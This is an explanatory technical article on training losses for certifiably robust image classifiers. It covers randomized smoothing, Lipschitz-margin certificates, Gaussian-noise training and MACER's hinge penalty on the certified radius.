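# Training losses that combine cross-entropy with margin and Gaussian-noise terms for certified robustness

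## Certified radius and margin

A classifier is certifiably robust if its predictions come with a proof that no small change to the input can alter them. The certified radius is the size of the largest change the proof covers. A neural network trained only for accuracy usually has a small certified radius or none, so researchers have designed training losses (the functions that training minimises) to enlarge it. Most of these losses keep cross-entropy, the standard loss for accuracy, and add terms that reward a large margin between the correct class and the runner-up, correct predictions on inputs with Gaussian noise added, or both.

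The demand for proofs of robustness grew out of adversarial examples. By searching, an attacker can usually find a change to a photograph that is too faint for a person to notice but makes an image classifier name the wrong object. Random noise of the same size seldom has that effect. Adversarial training, the most successful practical defence, runs such searches during training and teaches the network to classify the altered images correctly. But as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, one can say only that a specific attack failed against such a network, and stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound.

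A certificate covers every change within the radius, including changes that no known attack would find. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) uses two examples to show that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network trained on heavily altered images may resist attack even though nobody can prove that it does. A linear classifier is easy to certify because a formula gives the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

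Distance here means the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues note that on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel completely, or 1,000 pixels by 8 out of 255 brightness steps each.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one that has a certificate. The starting point is a base classifier f, the neural network that training produces. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f picks most often when Gaussian noise is present in the input:

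g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each input coordinate and is the same for every input. Lecuyer and colleagues used tools from differential privacy to prove the first guarantee for classifiers of this kind. Cohen and colleagues then proved the best possible guarantee.

Write p_A for the probability that f returns its most likely class under noise, and p_B for the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer at every point closer to x than

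R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. This is the two-sided form of the radius. A simpler form needs only p_A. All the other classes together have probability 1 − p_A, so p_B cannot be larger than that, and Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) equals −Φ⁻¹(p_A). Substituting gives the one-sided form:

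R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

When g classifies an input correctly, p_A is the input's noisy accuracy, the probability that the base classifier gives the correct class under Gaussian noise. The theorem also certifies g's incorrect predictions.

For a given change δ to the input, the proof finds the lowest probability with which f could return class A under noise centred at x + δ, knowing only that f returns class A with probability p_A under the same noise centred at x. An argument close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the worst possible f is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Shifting the noise by δ moves its centre ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations towards that boundary, which lowers the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). This value stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, a change of length 0.3 could lower the probability to about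 0.75, and a change of length 0.64, the limit of the guarantee, could lower it to one half.

Since f could be the linear classifier in this argument, nobody can certify a larger ball from its class probabilities alone. The theorem does not depend on f's internal structure, so it applies to networks of any size and design.

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, compare the one-sided and two-sided forms of the radius. The one-sided radius never exceeds the two-sided one, and the gap matters most for uncertain inputs. Suppose σ = 0.5, the top class has probability 0.45 and the runner-up 0.25. The one-sided form certifies nothing, because Φ⁻¹(0.45) is negative, while the two-sided form gives a radius of about 0.14. The two-sided form is harder to certify from samples, because both probabilities are estimated from the same samples and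 a valid certificate has to limit the error in all the class estimates at once. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the classes, which substantially reduces the certified radius when there are 1,000 of them. Delattre and colleagues recover part of this loss by grouping the unlikely classes together, which typically leaves three to five groups.

### Certifying an input by sampling

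Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure runs 100 noisy copies of the input through the base classifier and selects the most frequent class. It then runs 100,000 fresh copies and counts the votes for that class. Reusing the first copies would bias the estimate upward, because the class was selected for having the most votes among them. The procedure uses the second count to compute a lower confidence limit on the probability of that class, at 99.9% confidence. If the limit exceeds one half, the procedure returns the class and the one-sided radius, computed with the limit in place of p_A. Otherwise it abstains. Because the limit is estimated from samples, there is a chance of at most 0.1% that the procedure returns a radius that does not hold.

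For σ = 0.5, and leaving sampling error aside for a moment, the one-sided formula gives:

| Noisy accuracy p_A | Φ⁻¹(p_A) | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 1.55 |

Raising the noisy accuracy p_A by nine percentage points, from 0.9 to 0.99, adds 0.52 to the radius. Raising it by less than one more point, to 0.999, adds another 0.38. When p_A is 0.5, the radius grows by about 2.5σ per unit of p_A. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that this rate exceeds 1,000σ when p_A is close to 1. Training with a loss that rewards a large radius therefore strongly favors removing the last few errors under noise on inputs that the network already handles well.

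Sampling reduces these figures slightly. If 99,900 of the 100,000 copies vote for the same class, the lower limit on its probability is about 0.9987 and the radius is 1.50 instead of 1.55. Sampling also caps the radius, even for a base classifier that never errs. If a class has true probability p, all n copies vote for it with probability pⁿ. When they all agree, the lower limit on p at error probability α is therefore α^(1/n). For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, this limit is 0.99993 and the maximum radius is about 3.8σ.

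The maximum certified radius is thus about 0.95 at σ = 0.25, 1.9 at σ = 0.5 and 3.8 at σ = 1. Drawing more noise samples raises it very slowly, and a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million samples. In practice, certifying larger radii means raising σ, which gives the base classifier noisier images to recognise.

Certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one image from CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes, and 110 seconds for one from ImageNet. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at that speed takes more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. Using the smoothed classifier without a certificate is much faster, and a prediction from 100 noise samples took 0.15 seconds.

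Some methods reduce the computation needed for certification by stopping early or using fewer noise samples for clear-cut inputs. Park and colleagues instead train a second network to predict the vote shares from the unaltered input in a single pass, then subtract a safety offset set once on held-out data. Certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of what sampling achieves with a fixed number of samples. However, their guarantee holds with high probability for inputs from the same distribution as the held-out data, whereas the sampling guarantee holds for each input individually.

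### Margin and Lipschitz constant

An older route to a certificate needs no noise and no sampling. A neural network assigns a score to each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the lead of the correct class's score over the highest other score:

M(x) = F_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of F_j(x)

where F is the vector of scores and y the correct class. If the margin is positive, the prediction is right. It stays right until some change to the input has brought the margin down to zero, so the certificate only needs a limit on how fast the margin can fall.

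The Lipschitz constant L supplies that limit. It is an upper limit on how fast the score vector can change per unit change of the input: moving the input by δ moves the scores by a distance of at most L‖δ‖. The worst use of that distance is to lower the correct score and raise a rival's by equal amounts, which shrinks the lead by √2 · L‖δ‖. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, concluded that no change smaller than

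R = M(x) / (√2 · L)

can make the network err. Once L is known, this certificate costs one pass through the network and involves no probability.

A large margin alone does not guarantee robustness. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes every margin ten times larger but leaves the predictions and each input's distance from the decision boundary unchanged. The Lipschitz constant also grows tenfold, so the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant stays the same. Brau and colleagues show how much margin and distance to the boundary can differ in real networks. On one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary ResNet-56 (a common image network with 56 layers) had a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. On the same image, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a margin of only 0.34, which corresponds to a certified radius of 0.24.

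Computing L exactly is intractable for all but small networks. The product of the layers' constants is an upper limit on L that is easy to compute, but for ordinary deep networks it is too large to be useful. Delattre and colleagues calculated this product for several versions of ResNet-110 and got values between about 10¹⁰ and 3 × 10¹². With a limit of 10¹⁰, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of less than a billionth. They also searched near individual inputs for the steepest change and got estimates between 3.8 and 235, but these cannot replace the upper limit because a search may miss the steepest direction. For LiResNet, an architecture designed for Lipschitz control, the product was between 6 and 37, never more than twice the local estimate. Such architectures have their own training losses, which work on the margin directly.

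The certified radius is valid only if L is a true upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Some common methods approach a layer's constant from below, so stopping them early makes L too small and inflates the radius. Software bugs can be just as damaging. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of a published certifier that had passed one model as robust on 98.42% of a handwritten-digit test set at radius 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share of the set.

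### Smoothing as a margin certificate

The smoothing radius and the Lipschitz radius have the same form. The link is a lemma in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019). Averaging any function with values between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise of level σ, then applying Φ⁻¹ to the average, gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ.

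To use the lemma, take the function that equals 1 wherever the base classifier returns a given class and 0 everywhere else. Its average over the noise is the probability of that class. Write G_A = Φ⁻¹(p_A) and G_B = Φ⁻¹(p_B) for the two leading classes. Moving the input by δ can lower G_A by at most ‖δ‖/σ, and can raise G_B by at most the same amount. The lead G_A − G_B therefore shrinks at a rate of at most 2/σ, and the prediction holds for every change shorter than

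(G_A − G_B) / (2/σ) = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

This is the two-sided radius again, now in the shape of a margin divided by a rate of change. (The rate is 2/σ, with a 2 where the Lipschitz certificate has √2, because the lemma limits each class separately, while L limits the score vector as a whole.)

The inverse-normal transform Φ⁻¹ is essential for certifying large radii. Salman and colleagues also derive a Lipschitz constant for the smoothed probability without Φ⁻¹, which at σ = 1 is √(2/π), or about 0.80. That constant gives a valid certificate, but its radius can never exceed 0.63, even for a base classifier that never errs. A single constant has to allow for the steepest slope at any probability. Where the probability is p, the slope cannot exceed the standard normal density at Φ⁻¹(p), which is 0.40 at p = 0.5 and only 0.027 at p = 0.99. A smoothed probability close to 1 can therefore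 fall only slowly at first, and Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale by just enough to account for this.

The certified radius is a margin divided by a bound on how fast the classifier's output can change. This bound is fixed before training, either by choosing σ in randomized smoothing or by designing the network around a known Lipschitz constant L, so the loss can enlarge only the margin. Smoothing provides a known bound for any network but requires sampling to certify, while a Lipschitz network can be certified in one pass but its design must be restricted.

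### Measures of success and the shape of the losses

A certified radius measures how stable a prediction is but not whether it is correct, so classifiers are usually evaluated by certified accuracy, which combines the two. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. Clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered inputs, is the value at r = 0. For smoothed classifiers, an abstention counts as an error. One of the ImageNet models that Cohen and colleagues trained, at σ = 0.25, had a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5.

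Certified accuracy falls as the radius r grows, and the curves for two classifiers often cross, which makes it hard to say which is better. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) therefore also reported the average certified radius (ACR) in *MACER*. ACR is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero, and it equals the area under the curve. For example, their CIFAR-10 baseline at σ = 0.25, a network trained on noisy images with cross-entropy alone, had a certified accuracy of 75% at radius 0, 60% at 0.25, 43% at 0.5, 26% at 0.75 and zero at 1.0, which is beyond the sampling ceiling. Joining those points with straight lines gives an area of 0.416, which matches the ACR in their table. The measure has become common, although Sun and colleagues argue that it rewards progress on the wrong inputs.

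None of these measures can be used directly as a training loss. They depend on counts of right and wrong answers, which do not change when the network's weights change slightly, so they provide no useful gradient for training. The losses use smoother substitutes instead.

Cross-entropy is the stand-in for accuracy. The network converts its scores into probabilities that add up to one, and cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct class. It is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 0.11 for 0.9 and 0.01 for 0.99. Raising the probability from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore lowers cross-entropy by only about 0.1, while the same increase in noisy accuracy nearly doubles the certified radius. This comparison is suggestive, although the probability a network assigns to a class on one noisy copy differs from its noisy accuracy over many copies.

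The second stand-in is the hinge penalty, max(0, target − quantity), where the quantity can be the certified radius or the margin. The penalty falls linearly to zero as the quantity reaches the target and stays at zero beyond it, so it contributes no gradient for inputs that already exceed the target. With a target radius of 1.0, an input with a radius of 0.6 has a penalty of 0.4, and an input with a radius of 1.3 has a penalty of zero.

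Zhai and colleagues explain why a loss should have both parts. A classifier can fail to be certifiably correct at radius r in exactly two ways: it misclassifies the input, or it classifies the input correctly with a radius smaller than r. They put one term against each failure, cross-entropy against the first and a hinge penalty against the second. The resulting sum resembles two earlier losses from adversarial training, TRADES and adversarial logit pairing, which also add a robustness term to a classification term but build it from a particular adversarial example. The losses for certified robustness vary in what they penalise and in how many penalties they use, but most of them fit one template:

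loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ · (first robustness penalty) + λ₂ · (second robustness penalty) + …

Each weight λ sets how much accuracy the designer will risk for a larger radius. If every weight is zero, only cross-entropy remains, which already works for training the base classifier when applied to noisy inputs.

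## Cross-entropy on inputs with Gaussian noise

Gaussian training is the simplest way to prepare a base classifier for randomized smoothing. It keeps cross-entropy as the only term in the loss and changes the inputs instead. Cohen and colleagues adopted it from Lecuyer and colleagues. One training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. For each image x, draw m noise vectors δ₁, …, δₘ from N(0, σ²I), normally at the noise level planned for certification.
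3. Add each noise vector to the image and run the m noisy copies through the network.
4. Compute the cross-entropy of each copy against the label y of the original image, and average over the copies and the batch.
5. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this average.

For a single image the loss is

(1/m) · Σᵢ CE(x + δᵢ, y)

The standard implementation uses one noisy copy per image (m = 1), while some later work uses several. Each pass through the data draws fresh noise, so the network never trains on the same noisy image twice.

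The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, but it gives a useful radius only if the base classifier is right on most noisy copies of the input. Ordinary training does not prepare a network for these copies, because they lie far from any image in the ordinary training set. In d dimensions, nearly every noise vector has length close to σ√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so at σ = 0.25 the noise has length about 14, while the largest radius that sampling can certify at that noise level is about 0.95.

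Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, measured how much accuracy networks trained without noise lose when used as base classifiers for smoothing. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the median class fell from 91% without smoothing to 15% at σ = 0.12 and zero at σ = 0.25. On ImageNet, it fell from 78% to 10% at σ = 0.25 and zero at σ = 0.5.

A network can learn some tolerance of noise from a small share of noisy training images. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) added noise to between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained ten networks at each setting. Adding noise to 10% of the images substantially reduced the loss on noisy test images, with little harm on clean ones. However, they did not smooth or certify their networks. A large certified radius requires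 near-perfect accuracy under noise, so Gaussian training adds noise to every image. Any drop in the base classifier's accuracy on clean images does not affect the smoothed classifier, which runs the base classifier only on noisy copies.

### From noisy cross-entropy to certified radius

Low cross-entropy on noisy copies guarantees high noisy accuracy, and the proof is short. Let q be the probability that the network gives the correct class on one noisy copy. If the network misclassifies the copy, some other class has a probability at least as high as q. The two cannot add up to more than one, so q is at most one half and the cross-entropy, −ln q, is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. On correctly classified copies the cross-entropy is at least zero. Averaging over all the noise around one input gives

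mean noisy cross-entropy ≥ ln 2 · (1 − p_A)

Dividing by ln 2 gives an upper bound on the error rate under noise. Write L for the mean noisy cross-entropy. Then p_A ≥ 1 − L/ln 2, and the one-sided formula gives

R ≥ σΦ⁻¹(1 − L/ln 2)

whenever L is below half of ln 2, or about 0.347. For a mean of 0.1 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms), the error rate is at most 0.144, p_A is at least 0.856 and the radius is at least about 1.06σ.

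| Mean noisy cross-entropy L | Noisy accuracy p_A at least | Certified radius at least about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.567 | 0.17σ |
| 0.1 | 0.856 | 1.06σ |
| 0.01 | 0.986 | 2.19σ |
| 0.001 | 0.9986 | 2.98σ |

The bound works in only one direction, so an input can have high noisy accuracy without low cross-entropy. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy has a noisy accuracy of 1, but its cross-entropy is 0.51, for which the bound guarantees nothing. Gaussian training continues to raise the network's confidence on such an input even though the network already classifies every noisy copy correctly.

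The bound also applies to each input separately. A mean loss of 0.1 over a whole training set limits the average error rate under noise, but a few inputs can still have very high losses and no certified radius.

### Two ways to average several copies

With several noisy copies per image, there are two natural ways to combine them. Gaussian training takes the logarithm of q for each copy and averages the results. The alternative is to average q over the copies first and take the logarithm afterwards. The logarithm is a concave function, so Jensen's inequality settles which loss is larger:

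mean of (−ln q) ≥ −ln(mean of q)

The two losses are equal only if q is the same on every copy. With a single copy per image, there is nothing to average, so the losses are equal.

Cohen and colleagues also use this inequality to justify Gaussian training. They would ideally maximise the sum of log p_A over the training inputs, but p_A has no useful gradient. They therefore replace each right-or-wrong vote with the probability q and use the logarithm of its mean. This replacement is an approximation, unlike the ln 2 argument, which is exact. Gaussian training minimises an upper bound on the resulting loss.

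If q is 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.1 on another, the loss is 1.20 using the mean of the logarithms and 0.69 using the logarithm of the mean. If q is 0.5 on both copies, both losses are 0.69. Gaussian training thus rewards similar values of q across the noise, while the alternative rewards only a high average.

The gradients differ even more. Under Gaussian training, the gradient with respect to the correct class's score has size (1 − q)/m for each copy, which is 0.05 for the good copy and 0.45 for the bad one. Taking the logarithm last replaces the factor 1/m with the copy's q divided by the sum of q over all copies, which makes the gradient 0.09 for both. The gradient is then almost zero on a copy where q is close to zero, so training can leave that copy misclassified and raise q on other copies instead.

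A majority vote can still be correct if training neglects a few very hard noisy copies, but a large radius allows very few errors. The fraction of copies misclassified is at most twice the difference between 1 and the mean probability of the correct class. A loss of 0.1 therefore guarantees a noisy accuracy of only 0.81 and a radius of about 0.88σ when the logarithm is taken after averaging, compared with 0.856 and about 1.06σ for the same loss in Gaussian training.

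### Choosing the noise level

The noise level has a larger effect on a Gaussian-trained classifier than any other setting. Sun and colleagues report these certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 for Gaussian training with four noisy copies per image:

| σ | Clean accuracy | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81.3% | 50.0% | 32.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 34.0% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0 |
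| 1.0 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 29.4% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |

Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy by 30 points, but it lets the classifier certify some inputs at larger radii than is possible at lower noise. The original networks of Cohen and colleagues show the same pattern at slightly lower levels, with clean accuracies of 77%, 66% and 47%. An ordinary ResNet-18 without smoothing reaches about 93%.

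Under the formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), doubling σ doubles an input's certified radius only if noisy accuracy stays the same. An input with p_A = 0.99 at σ = 0.25 has a radius of 0.58, and at σ = 0.5 it keeps at least that radius if p_A stays above 0.88. If p_A drops below one half, the input loses its one-sided certificate. Mohapatra and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-10 for σ up to 3.0. The mean radius of the correctly classified inputs rose throughout, from 0.34 at σ = 0.12 to 1.80 at σ = 3.0. But so many inputs were no longer classified correctly that the average certified radius over all inputs peaked at 0.51, at σ = 0.5, and fell to 0.32 at σ = 3.0.

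Larger images tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues show this by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels, which halves the noise level. A classifier that shrinks images this way before passing them to a low-resolution classifier can therefore use twice the σ, with the same noisy accuracy and twice the certified radius. This helps explain why Gaussian training at σ = 1.0 still reaches 43.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet in Sun and colleagues' tests, despite the 1,000 classes.

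The best σ also varies from input to input, so no single value suits them all. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) use a second smoothed network to choose σ for each input. They prove that the certificate remains valid if the chosen σ is constant throughout the certified ball, which the second network's certificate guarantees. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii. To train the second network, they estimate the radius of each training input at every candidate σ and use the best σ as its label. The method performs well at both small and large radii on CIFAR-10, but inference takes about 60% more computation.

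### Training noise that differs from certification noise

The theorem does not require the training noise to match the certification noise. Cohen and colleagues tested whether matching them helps by certifying at σ = 0.5 and varying the training noise. Certified accuracy was lower whenever the two differed, and training with too little noise reduced it more than training with too much. A plausible reason is that a network trained under light noise may rely on details that heavier noise destroys, while features that survive heavy noise are still visible under lighter noise.

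In *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, Pal and Sulam (2023) trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 at many closely spaced noise levels between 0 and 1, then smoothed each network at a range of levels. Some training noise always helped, but the best training noise level did not always equal the smoothing noise level.

The two results can be reconciled because Pal and Sulam measured only clean accuracy, while Cohen and colleagues compared certified accuracy across radii. Training at a noise level slightly different from the one used for certification could well improve clean accuracy without improving certified accuracy. Matching the two levels is a sensible default, and anyone who departs from it has more reason to train with more noise than with less.

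### Why noise costs accuracy

The lost accuracy depends on the shape of the decision regions (the sets of inputs that the classifier assigns to each class) as well as on how much the noise hides the content of the image. For a two-class linear classifier, Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing changes no prediction at any σ, and that the certified radius equals the exact distance to the boundary. More noise brings p_A closer to one half, but the majority vote stays the same. Smoothing changes predictions only when the boundary is not flat.

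Mohapatra and colleagues study regions that fit inside a ball of radius R. Near the edge of such a region most of the noise lands outside it, so smoothing hands the edge to other classes and the region shrinks. As σ grows, even the centre loses its majority and the region vanishes. For two classes in d dimensions they prove that this happens at the latest when

σ > R · √(2/d)

All images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fit inside a ball of radius √d/2. Substituting that radius for R gives a limit on σ of about 0.71 at any resolution, so a class whose region stays within that ball has no certified inputs at σ = 1.0.

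Networks trained with Gaussian noise certify many inputs at σ = 1.0, including 36.5% of the CIFAR-10 test set at radius 0.5, so their decision regions must extend far beyond the space of possible images. Training with noise extends the regions because it places labelled examples outside that space.

Mohapatra and colleagues also prove that unbounded regions shrink if they fit inside a sufficiently narrow cone, and for CIFAR-10 any cone with a half-angle below 83 degrees is narrow enough. Training with noise offsets the shrinking unevenly, because it enlarges compact classes more than spread-out ones, and at high σ some compact classes take space from the others. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with matched noise, accuracy on the best class fell from 93% at σ = 0.12 to 73% at σ = 1.0, while accuracy on the worst class fell from 68% to 21%, a difference that average clean accuracy does not show.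 In one of these networks, the worst class at both noise levels was "cat".

Noise in training also limits what the network can learn. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) prove in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* that above a certain noise level, noisy training can no longer fit some labelings of the training data that ordinary training could fit. For example, if a single cat photograph is surrounded by photographs of dogs, then with enough noise the noisy dogs outnumber the noisy cat everywhere, even at the cat's own position, and the network fits the training data best by answering "dog". This restriction also makes accuracy on the training set a better guide to accuracy on new data. In experiments with random labels, more noise brought the two closer together but considerably reduced accuracy.

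Pal and Sulam find that training noise can repair or worsen the damage from smoothing, depending on the distance between separate regions of the same class, which they call the interference distance. If the regions are far apart, training noise shrinks each one and smoothing then shrinks it again, so training without noise would be better. If they are close together, training noise can fill the gap between them. In a one-dimensional example, smoothing alone erases two neighbouring intervals of a class. Training noise first merges the intervals into one. This merged interval survives smoothing, with errors only in the narrow gap.

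Training noise improves results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which Pal and Sulam take as a sign that real images belong to the close-together case. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because their theory assumes that a network trained without noise still gives the best possible answers on noisy images. The collapse of such networks at σ = 0.25 suggests that real ones fall far short of this, so training noise would help them even if the regions were far apart.

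Better training can recover only part of the lost accuracy. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) note that arbitrarily wide noise makes the smoothed classifier almost constant, and therefore robust but useless for classification. They prove a limit for every noise distribution, under the mild condition that inputs a distance of 1 apart remain distinguishable after smoothing. If certification uses only the class probabilities under noise, the Euclidean radius it guarantees at a fixed, moderate level of confidence cannot grow with the input dimension. Gaussian noise already achieves this limit up to a constant factor.

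### When errors become rare

In Gaussian training, the noisy copies that the network gets wrong or nearly wrong produce the largest gradients. When the network gives the correct class probability q = 0.1 on a copy, the gradient with respect to that class's score has magnitude 0.9, compared with 0.01 when q = 0.99. Sun and colleagues found that in a CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.5, the average gradient from easy inputs, those with noisy accuracy above one half, was less than half as large as the average gradient from hard inputs.

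Training with cross-entropy on noisy inputs is reasonable for accuracy but increases the certified radius slowly. If an input has reached a noisy accuracy of 0.999, then 100 passes through the training set with four noisy copies per pass produce 400 copies of it, of which on average fewer than one is misclassified. Yet removing nine tenths of the remaining errors would raise the input's radius from 3.09σ to 3.72σ. Sun and colleagues observe that random draws hardly ever find a useful noise sample at this stage, so they search for hard noise instead. Cohen and colleagues had already suspected that Gaussian training could be improved, and suggested training the base classifier to maximise certified accuracy at a chosen radius.

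## A hinge penalty on the certified radius

MACER (maximising the certified radius), by Zhai and colleagues, trains the base classifier to increase its certified radius. It estimates each image's radius from a handful of noisy copies. If the classifier labels the image correctly but the radius is below a target, the loss adds a hinge penalty to the cross-entropy. MACER does not search for adversarial examples, so a pass through CIFAR-10 takes about a quarter as long as adversarial training of a smoothed classifier, though still sixteen times as long as Gaussian training with one noisy copy.

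### An upper bound on certified error

The two ways to fail at radius r, a wrong prediction and a correct one whose certified radius R is too small, exclude each other, so the certified error is a sum:

certified error = 1{g(x) ≠ y} + 1{g(x) = y and R < r}

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. Zhai and colleagues replace each term with a surrogate that training can minimise. They require the surrogate to be an upper bound on the error it replaces, so that a low loss guarantees a low error. It must also be differentiable with respect to the network's weights, and computing it and its gradient must be numerically stable.

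Cross-entropy replaces the misclassification term. On a misclassified input, cross-entropy is at least ln 2, about 0.69, as in the bound for Gaussian training. Zhai and colleagues state the bound as if this minimum were 1, which is true only for base-2 logarithms. The error is harmless because changing the base only rescales cross-entropy relative to the penalty.

A hinge penalty replaces the other term:

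λ · max(0, r + s − R) · 1{g(x) = y}

The slack s is a small positive distance added to r to set the target radius. Without it, an input with a radius just under r would have a penalty close to zero but still count as a full error. Because the target is r + s, every input with R < r falls short of it by more than s, so the penalty exceeds 1 if λ is at least 1/s.

At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, Zhai and colleagues use λ = 12 and a target r + s of 1.0. The slack s must be at least 1/12, so the penalty bounds the robustness error at every radius up to about 0.92. The bound is loose. For example, an input with a radius of 0.27 has a penalty of 8.8 but can count as only one error.

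### Probabilities in place of votes

Because counted votes provide no useful gradient, MACER uses soft smoothing, which averages the network's probabilities over the noise instead of its votes. The probabilities come from the softmax function:

probability of class c = exp(βu_c) / Σⱼ exp(βu_j)

where u is the vector of scores and β, the inverse temperature, controls how sharply the softmax separates the classes. Write z_y for the average probability of the correct class over the noise and z_r for the highest average among the other classes. If z_y is larger, the soft smoothed classifier is right, and its certified radius is

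R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(z_y) − Φ⁻¹(z_r)]

This is the two-sided radius with average probabilities in place of vote shares. It certifies the soft classifier because the lemma of Salman and colleagues covers any function with values between 0 and 1, such as a softmax probability.

A larger β brings the soft radius closer to the radius from votes. If the correct class leads its only rival by 0.2 in score, its probability is 0.55 at β = 1 and 0.96 at β = 16. As β goes to infinity, every probability becomes 0 or 1 and soft smoothing becomes ordinary smoothing. But the gradient through the softmax is proportional to βz(1 − z), where z is the probability on a single copy, so when β is very large, only copies close to the decision boundary contribute a gradient. Salman and colleagues warned that a large β can make training unstable. Zhai and colleagues found that training stays stable if the large β applies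 only to the penalty, where they use β = 16.

Certification is still done by counting votes, because a vote is a yes-or-no outcome with an exact confidence limit, while an average of probabilities needs a more general and weaker inequality. With 100,000 samples and an error probability of 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality subtracts about 0.006 from the average, which caps the radius at 2.5σ. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which accounts for how much the probabilities vary, raises the cap to about 3.6σ, but counting votes allows 3.8σ. Zhai and colleagues certified nine CIFAR-10 networks both ways, and counting votes consistently gave larger radii.

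### Limiting the slope

The inverse normal function Φ⁻¹ is very steep near 0 and 1. Its slope is 2.5 at a probability of 0.5, about 38 at 0.99 and about 297 at 0.999, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. Maximising the soft radius directly would therefore produce exploding gradients on the inputs the network classifies best.

The hinge removes this danger because it has no gradient beyond the target. The lead on the inverse-normal scale is ξ = Φ⁻¹(z_y) − Φ⁻¹(z_r), and the target lead is γ = 2(r + s)/σ. The penalty is active only while ξ is below γ, and Zhai and colleagues prove that the slopes are bounded in that range. In their proof, z_r cannot exceed one half, so Φ⁻¹(z_r) is never positive and Φ⁻¹(z_y) must stay below γ.

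For the value they use, γ = 8, that argument alone would allow slopes above 10¹⁴. A tighter limit follows because z_r is at most 1 − z_y, which makes ξ at least twice Φ⁻¹(z_y). Φ⁻¹(z_y) therefore stays below 4, where the slope is about 7,500.

### The loss and the training step

With averages over k noisy copies, the complete loss for one image is

loss = −ln z_y + (λσ/2) · max(0, γ − ξ) · 1{z_y > z_r}

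The penalty is λ times the gap between the target radius γσ/2 and the estimated radius. The average in the cross-entropy term uses the ordinary softmax with β = 1. Zhai and colleagues chose these settings:

| Symbol | Role | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | Noise level | 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 |
| k | Noisy copies per image | 16 | 2 |
| β | Sharpness of the softmax in the penalty | 16 | 16 |
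| γ | Target lead; the target radius is γσ/2 | 8 | 8 |
| λ | Weight of the penalty | 12, 4, and 0 followed by 12 | 6, 3, 3 |

The three values of λ belong to the three noise levels in order. One training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of n images with their labels.
2. Draw k Gaussian noise vectors for each image and add them to it.
3. Run all the copies through the network and average the class probabilities for each image.
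4. Select the images whose correct class has the highest average.
5. For each selected image, find the runner-up class and compute the lead ξ.
6. Add the cross-entropy of all n images to the hinge penalties of the selected images, and divide the total by n.
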